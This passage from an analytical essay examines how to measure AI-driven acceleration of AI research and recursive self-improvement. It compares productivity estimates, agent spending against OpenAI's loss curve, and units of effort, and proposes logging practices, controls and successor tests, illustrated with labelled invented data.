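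Measured per effective hour of labour, research at Anthropic has become much less productive. If progress per year doubled while effective labour rose tenfold, each effective hour now yields a fifth as much progress as before. Progress per hour of human work would have doubled if the number of researchers had stayed the same, and risen by less if it had grown. All of these figures are compatible with the same benchmark scores.

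#### How the estimate depends on the acceleration

The next table applies the same reasoning to METR's range of estimates. It assumes that AI caused 80% of the extra progress, that software used to account for half of total growth, and that labour and compute have equal weights. It leaves out Cotra's final adjustment for improvements getting harder to find.

| Progress per year, compared with before | Part due to AI | Software progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
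|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.08 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 2.0 times | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 2.52 times | 4.0 times | 16 times |

Squaring magnifies every error in the estimate of progress. A measured acceleration of 1.4 implies an uplift of less than 3, while one of 2.9 implies 16. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the part of the acceleration due to AI at 1.7, slightly below the 1.8 in the third row. They also stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes far more than a 1.7-fold increase in employees' productivity.

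The same calculation can estimate progress from work. Anthropic reported that its engineers produced 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024, though it warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR applied standard economic models to this figure, assuming that each line of code was as good as before, and all of them implied a researcher uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. With the same weights as in the table, an uplift of 2 speeds up software progress by a factor of about 1.4 and overall progress by about 1.2. Lines of code per day could therefore rise eightfold while overall progress speeds up by as little as a fifth.

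### The sceptics' reply

Inferring a gain in labour from faster progress works only if AI caused the acceleration. An earlier speed-up gives some reason to doubt that it did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. A new method can evidently almost double the pace of progress. Anyone who attributed the whole change to labour would have inferred an enormous rise in researchers' productivity.

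Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar point about the recent acceleration. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. With fixed compute, the loop accelerates progress only if the three stages together are strong enough. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. But some of the faster progress came because improvements were easier to find, as with reinforcement learning, and that part is evidence about the third stage.

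Attributing more of the acceleration to easier progress implies a smaller labour uplift and a higher return to each unit of effort. Anyone who doubts that AI helps much with research therefore has to accept that ordinary research has a higher return, at least for now.

Another reason for caution is that experiments need compute, and some economists expect a shortage of it to cancel out almost all the benefit of extra labour. Davidson argues that the recent acceleration rules out the strongest form of this view, since labour sped up and compute did not, but this again assumes that labour was the main cause of the acceleration. He thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later, when agents can propose far more experiments than the company can run. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes, but the supporting analysis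 is among the material Anthropic removed.

Anthropic's employees gave a figure close to Cotra's, estimating in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. People may base their answers on the tasks where AI helps most, as METR's own staff did when METR studied them. Brinsa adds that an experiment set up in an afternoon can still wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping.

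*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) presents the two figures as similar results. Their agreement only weakly supports an uplift of 10, because the polls are unreliable and Cotra's estimate could easily be several times higher or lower.

### OpenAI's loss curve and its agent spending

OpenAI has published figures for both progress and effort, but in separate records. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), measures progress by the log-perplexity, or loss, of successive models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text.

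Cotra and Denain used these data to find the sevenfold acceleration since February 2026 described earlier. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so the trend may differ for other kinds of text.

Effort can be measured by how much OpenAI's researchers use agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. Emberson analysed this use in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In mid-August, the median researcher used over $600 worth a day and the top tenth used over $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By November, the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

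The table combines the two trends, assuming the loss keeps falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, or 0.013 a month, while agent use doubles every month from a starting value of 1.

| Month | Fall in loss | Agent use | Fall in loss per unit of agent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 1 | 0.0130 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 2 | 0.0065 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 4 | 0.0033 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 8 | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 16 | 0.0008 |
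| 6 | 0.013 | 32 | 0.0004 |

Progress per month is steady, and seven times as fast as in earlier years, but spending on agents doubles every month, so the return per dollar halves. In the reversal condition, the gain ratio is 1 and the effort ratio is 2. The sevenfold increase in pace would offset less than three months of doubling in spending.

The return per dollar could stay constant only if the fall in loss doubled every month, as spending does. In the sixth month alone, the loss would have to fall by 0.42, more than it would fall in two and a half years at the recent rate. The loss can't keep falling like that, because some text is impossible to predict, which sets a lower limit on the loss. The return per dollar will therefore almost inevitably fall while spending doubles so fast, so the fall is little evidence of whether agents are useful.

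A delay between research and results would change the level of these returns but not their trend. Suppose agent use affects the loss only six months later. If use had been doubling every month all along, it was 64 times smaller when the work was done, so every return in the table would be 64 times higher, but returns would still halve each month.

#### Why this is not the return on agents

The calculation divides one trend by another, so it doesn't show that agents caused the fall in loss. Pretraining also depends on chips, data and human ideas. In one explanation, from the forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), these other inputs account for most of the change. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In this account, the loss dropped quickly once OpenAI solved the problem, because it could then apply the human research accumulated in that time and use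 chips it had been unable to exploit.

The timing fits this account. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the February break in the trend. But agents could have helped solve the problem or apply the accumulated ideas, so the post's alternative explanation is plausible but doesn't rule out a contribution from AI.

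Agent use is also too broad a measure of pretraining effort. Researchers use agents for reinforcement learning, safety work and much else that doesn't affect pretraining. If the share of agent use devoted to pretraining fell, the return on that share would fall more slowly than the table suggests. Customer prices may also differ from what running the agents costs OpenAI, which would further distort the measure.

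OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, lists agent use and the allocation of researchers' time as inputs, and code, experiments and ECI scores as outputs. Counting experiments as an output is reasonable for judging how busy researchers are, but when calculating a return on effort, the compute used by those experiments should count as an input.

The loss also leaves out part of what the effort achieves. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models with about the same loss, GPT-4o, which had a capability score of 127, and o3, which had a score of 149. Measured by loss, the work that raised the score had a return of almost zero.

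The two kinds of score also differ over the recent period, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its earlier trend but the capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Whatever the reason, dividing a capability index by agent use would give an even less favourable trend than dividing the loss by agent use, because the index has not sped up in the same way.

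If agent use doubles every month, its effect is nearly impossible to distinguish from that of time passing, as explained earlier for exponentially growing effort. A change in either trend would be more informative. If a backlog of ideas and chips caused the fall in loss, progress should slow once OpenAI uses it up, even if its researchers' use of agents keeps doubling.

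## Choosing the unit and reporting the run

Researchers should write down their question before looking at the results, because afterwards they will be tempted to pick whichever unit gives the most striking curve. Each question below requires a different unit.

| Question | Unit of effort | What to fix or state |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent getting better at improving itself? | Tokens and chip-hours for experiments | Both budgets, and the version each improver starts from |
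| How soon will it reach a given level? | Wall-clock hours | The number and type of chips |
| Does the run pay for itself? | Total money, including people's time | One price list, and the number of later tasks |
| Can it replace researchers? | Cost or hours, compared with measured human work | The people's experience, tools and budget |
| Could the loop sustain itself? | The input that runs out first | The supply of every input |

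### Matching the unit to the question

The kind of budget determines which improvements count. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. Each candidate agent worked on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed dollar budget for its tokens and experiments. The final agent read a short summary of its history rather than all of it, which made its prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts leave money for more attempts, so this change could raise the score under a fixed dollar budget, but the saving would not have helped if the number of attempts had been fixed instead.

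A figure in hours means little without a description of the hardware. *RSI-Env* (2026), an environment for testing self-improving agents, gives each run ten rounds of up to three hours each, on a cluster with 32 A800 chips for training and 32 for running models. It also reports the actual running time, because agents may finish early.

Whether a run pays for itself depends on how much people use the improved agent. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives a break-even condition that is easy to apply to money. If a run costs C, and the improved agent saves s on each later task but costs k per task to maintain, the run pays for itself after C/(s − k) tasks. A $7,000 run that saves 80 cents per task, with 10 cents of upkeep, needs 10,000 tasks to break even.

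Judging whether an agent could replace researchers requires comparing it with the people it would replace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours than to what a professional who knows the project well could do. Comparisons with human-built software also need care. On four benchmarks not used in an eight-day AIDE² run, the best agent from the run matched or beat one that Srikanth and colleagues' company had developed over two years. But that human-built agent had proposed all the changes in the run, so the two years of engineering were also an input.

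The scarcest input limits how long a run can continue. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents trained AI models for six days, with separate allowances for chips and for model calls. Grok 4.7 ran out of credit for model calls at hour 102 with 698 chip-hours unused, so more chips would not have kept it going.

### Compute, labour or money as the default

Some purposes, such as comparing many published runs, call for a single default unit. Compute is attractive because an operation remains the same unit over the years, whatever happens to prices and wages. Compute is also most of what an autonomous loop uses. Srikanth and colleagues argue that loops like AIDE² shift part of the bottleneck from expert effort towards compute, which would make compute the natural measure of the effort needed for further progress.

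But compute leaves out human work. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a robotics loop in which people made about two repairs to the harness for every change the loop accepted. Counting only chip-hours would credit the agent with the results of those repairs. Compute is also hard to total from outside, because tokens from different models take different amounts of processing.

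Human labour is a strong candidate for the unit of effort because research still depends on people, and their time is often the bottleneck. When it is, Sunehag notes, agents that take over coding can shorten a project even while total machine work rises. Human hours then predict the date of the next improvement better than chip-hours do. But the case for labour weakens as automation advances. A fully autonomous run uses no labour, so its return per human hour is undefined. Even before then, a fall in human hours may mean only that machines are doing far more of the work.

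Money can measure both human and machine effort, and it is the unit people use to decide whether to continue. A money budget also lets the agent choose between thinking for longer and running another experiment, whereas separate limits on tokens and chips partly fix that choice in advance.

The objection to using money is that the total depends on prices. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of self-improvement in robotics, therefore treats a budget as a list of separate quantities, such as training compute, testing compute, human time and energy. Anyone who converts the list into one number should state the rates and check how much the result changes under other rates. This is a good rule, and it makes money the best default of the three units, because readers who have the quantities can recalculate the total at any prices, whereas they can't work out missing human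 hours from a count of chip-hours.

### Comparing a successor with its producer

Sunehag's paper also contains a test of whether self-improvement is recursive. A system passes if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with strictly less work, or a greater improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires every generation in a chain to pass under the same evaluator and rule for counting work.

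The test measures each improvement from the score of the system that makes it. If a producer scoring 50 builds a successor scoring 55, the successor must build a system that scores higher still, for instance 60, because it has already reached 55 itself. When the gains are equal, a system that needs less work has a higher marginal return, so a chain that keeps passing the test is accelerating in the chosen unit.

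Sunehag illustrates this with a program that searches an unordered catalogue of the 16 possible four-digit strings of 0s and 1s. To find a string, it divides the catalogue by the first digit, then the second, and so on. It stores both halves of each split, which shortens later searches. Each of four rounds makes two more strings quick to find. The rounds take 735, 598, 525 and 484 instructions, so each successor needs less work than its producer.

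The work needed for each improvement cannot fall forever. If work is counted in whole steps, an improvement that takes 735 steps can be followed by at most 734 more of the same size, each taking fewer steps than the last. A longer chain would need larger improvements.

How much the work falls depends on how it is defined. The number of instructions falls by about a third from the first round to the last, while the number of digits read from the catalogue falls from 30 to 2, a 15-fold drop. The instruction count falls less because 459 instructions in every round go to fixed jobs, mainly writing out the old and new versions of the system.

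When people and machines both contribute, the conclusion can depend on how effort is defined. Suppose a producer and its successor each make a 5-point improvement, human work costs $150 an hour, and one person works 40 hours a week.

| Definition of work (invented data) | Producer | Successor | Does the successor pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| Chip-hours | 1,000 | 3,000 | No |
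| Cost at $2.50 per chip-hour | $8,500 | $9,000 | No |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $8,000 | $7,500 | Yes |
| Shortest time with 12 chips | 1 week | 1.5 weeks | No |
| Shortest time with 36 chips | 1 week | 0.5 weeks | Yes |

The last two rows use Sunehag's lower bound on time. If a project needs h hours of human work and m chip-hours, and H hours of human work and M chip-hours are available per week, it takes at least max(h/H, m/M) weeks. It takes longer if one kind of work has to wait for the other. The successor saves human time but needs three times as much compute, so it speeds up the project only if there are enough chips.

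Srikanth and colleagues ran a test of this kind, comparing a human-built agent with its successor, the best agent it had produced in the first 50 steps of their run. Each started by rewriting the same agent and had three runs of 50 steps. The average final score was 0.780 when the successor made the changes and 0.782 when the human-built agent did. The successor approached its final score after about 20 steps, and the human-built agent after about 40. The successor therefore looked no better at a fixed budget of 50 steps, but it may have reached a given score in fewer steps. Each agent had only three runs, and Srikanth and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

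Starting both improvers from the same version matters because two versions with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to improve. In an example from Chen and colleagues, versions A and B both score zero, but any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. An early improver tested on A and a later one tested on B would appear to differ by 0.7, although they are equally good.

A proper comparison runs an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with equal budgets, but few studies do this. Chen and colleagues reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, only four made this comparison. In one of these, MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

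### What to log at every iteration

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Score, with the number of tasks and repeats | Separates gains from chance |
| Fresh input, cached input and output tokens | Allows any pricing rule later |
| Model version and current prices | Separates a better agent from a better or cheaper model |
| Chip-hours and type of chip | Captures experiments that use no tokens |
| Start and end times, including waits | Separates faster work from shorter queues |
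| Human interventions, with the time they took | Shows which gains the agent made alone |
| Rejected candidates, with all of the above | Charges failed attempts to the run |

Readers can spot a misleading total more easily when a log records effort in several units. The ten agents in *RSI Arena* used 6,905 chip-hours and $1,050 of model calls. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the chips would have cost about $17,300, so model calls would be only about 6% of the total cost. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a system called ENPIRE that records both the time and the tokens needed to succeed at a task, so readers can see when it succeeds faster by using more tokens.

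Work on rejected candidates is the easiest effort to leave out of a report. The main AIDE² run made 99 proposals and accepted seven. In *The RSI Tax*, about 53% of the tokens that Meta-Harness used for improvement went to versions that no later task used. A log that listed only the versions in use would omit more than half of the tokens used for improvement.

A report should describe each human intervention as well as state how long it took. Restarting a crashed server and rewriting a faulty test may both take ten minutes, but only the second is likely to change what the agent learns.

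### Controls

Comparing against a frozen improver, as *Hyperagents* does, shows whether letting the improver change helps. In *SelfSearch* (2026), freezing the improver lowered average success on a set of programming tasks by 1.7 percentage points with a GPT model and 2.9 points with a DeepSeek model, so letting it change seems to have helped a little. This comparison cannot replace the successor test, because the two runs soon work on different versions of the agent.

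If researchers suspect that the agent's learned knowledge is the cause, they can freeze only that knowledge. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes letting an improver revise itself once with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once without it. The difference between the two results shows what the knowledge contributed.

The second control spends the same budget on repeated attempts. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) did this for nine problems with $20 each, and reports that independent random attempts matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs, on four. Attempts that could build on earlier ones matched or beat it on six. As in the earlier matched-budget results, a gain over the starting point was not enough to show that the elaborate method was worth its cost.

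Equal budgets should cover more than the number of attempts. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents try to improve existing training algorithms. The original algorithm and the agent's version each get twelve hours on the same hardware and are scored by the same evaluator, so only the code differs.

Held-out tasks, which are not used to choose changes, guard against an agent that learns the test. Chen and colleagues report that the Mendel Gödel Machine raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks it evolved on, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks.

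Held-out tests can also change the apparent trend. Over three rounds, a system called ECG-RSI cut the error rate on its own feedback set from 39.6% to 21.3%. Its gains on seven external benchmarks shrank sharply each round, from 13.1 points to 3.0 to 0.4.

Many studies lack these controls. Among the 90 studies, 60% tested on tasks not used for selection, 37% included a comparison with a matched budget, and 22% reran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results. The 60% may be too high, since the figure was 45% in a sample that people checked by hand.

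### How noise and hidden help distort the curve

A curve of the best score so far never falls, and it can rise even if the agent doesn't improve. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens when a loop scores a starting agent and 99 proposals that are no better, with independent random errors. On average, the loop accepts 4.2 of the proposals, and the best score rises by 2.5 standard errors. An agent that solves half of 60 tasks would therefore appear to gain about 16 percentage points.

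By the same calculation, a loop making no progress would accept seven or more of 99 proposals about 11% of the time. The seven acceptances in AIDE² are therefore weak evidence of improvement on their own. Its results on held-out benchmarks are much stronger evidence.

Selection also distorts the shape of the curve. In this model, the first nine proposals add about 1.5 standard errors to the best score and the next ninety add only 1.0. Chance alone therefore looks like deceleration and can make a steadily improving run seem to slow down. It can also look like acceleration if later iterations test many more candidates or test each one on fewer tasks.

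Re-testing the kept versions, as METR did in its speedruns, removes most of this false gain. In Athanor, a system that Chen and colleagues describe, the first test overstated the later average for 19 of 23 top candidates. The re-tested scores belong on the same graph as the best-so-far curve so readers can see the gap.

Unrecorded human help produces a different error. Suppose an agent gains 4 points from each block of 10 million tokens until an engineer spends a day rewriting one of its tools, after which it gains 8 points per block. The return per token has doubled, but the engineer may have caused the whole increase. Human help can also keep a failing loop running. The robotics loop with two repairs per accepted change ran for 123 rounds, and its changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the target task.

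### A rule for judging claims of acceleration

Anyone claiming acceleration should name the unit of effort and show that the marginal return in that unit rises over at least three blocks of iterations, by more than the error in the scores. They should measure gains with repeated tests on held-out tasks and count rejected candidates and human help as effort. Anyone claiming that the agent has become better at improving itself should also run the successor test with the same starting version and budget.

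Suppose a company announces that its agent's rate of self-improvement has tripled and publishes this log. Each block contains ten iterations, and the totals include rejected candidates.

| Invented data | Best development score | Held-out score | Hours | Tokens (millions) | Chip-hours | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | – | – | – | – |
| Block 1 | 38% | 36% | 40 | 20 | 100 | 2 |
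| Block 2 | 48% | 42% | 30 | 30 | 120 | 5 |
| Block 3 | 60% | 48% | 20 | 45 | 150 | 14 |

The company's figure comes from the development score, which rose by 0.20 points per hour in the first block and 0.60 in the third. On the held-out tasks, the return doubled, from 0.15 points per hour in the first block to 0.20 in the second and 0.30 in the third. If each version attempted 500 held-out tasks ten times, each score has a standard error of at most 0.7 points. The increase of 0.15 points per hour then has a standard error of about 0.06, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

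The run accelerated in wall-clock time, but the average number of chips in use tripled, from 2.5 to 7.5. The held-out return per chip-hour fell from 0.06 points to 0.04, and the return per million tokens fell from 0.30 to 0.13.

Measuring effort in dollars does not support the company's claim either. The held-out gain was 6 points in every block, while tokens, chip-hours and human hours all increased, so the return per dollar falls at any fixed prices. At $5 per million tokens, $2.50 per chip-hour and $150 per human hour, it drops from 9.2 points per $1,000 to 2.2. It is also unclear how much of the last block's gain came from the agent, because that block included 14 hours of human help.

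Suppose the company runs the successor test. It gives the first and last improvers the same starting agent, 20 million tokens and 100 chip-hours, with no human help. Over repeated runs, the first improver gains an average of 6 points and the last gains 9, each with a standard error of 0.8. The difference is more than two and a half times its standard error, which is good evidence that the agent has become better at improving agents.

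This is consistent with the falling return per token, because the later blocks started from stronger agents, which may be harder to improve. It doesn't show that the skill is growing at an increasing rate. To show that, the company would need to test at least one more improver, saved partway through the run.
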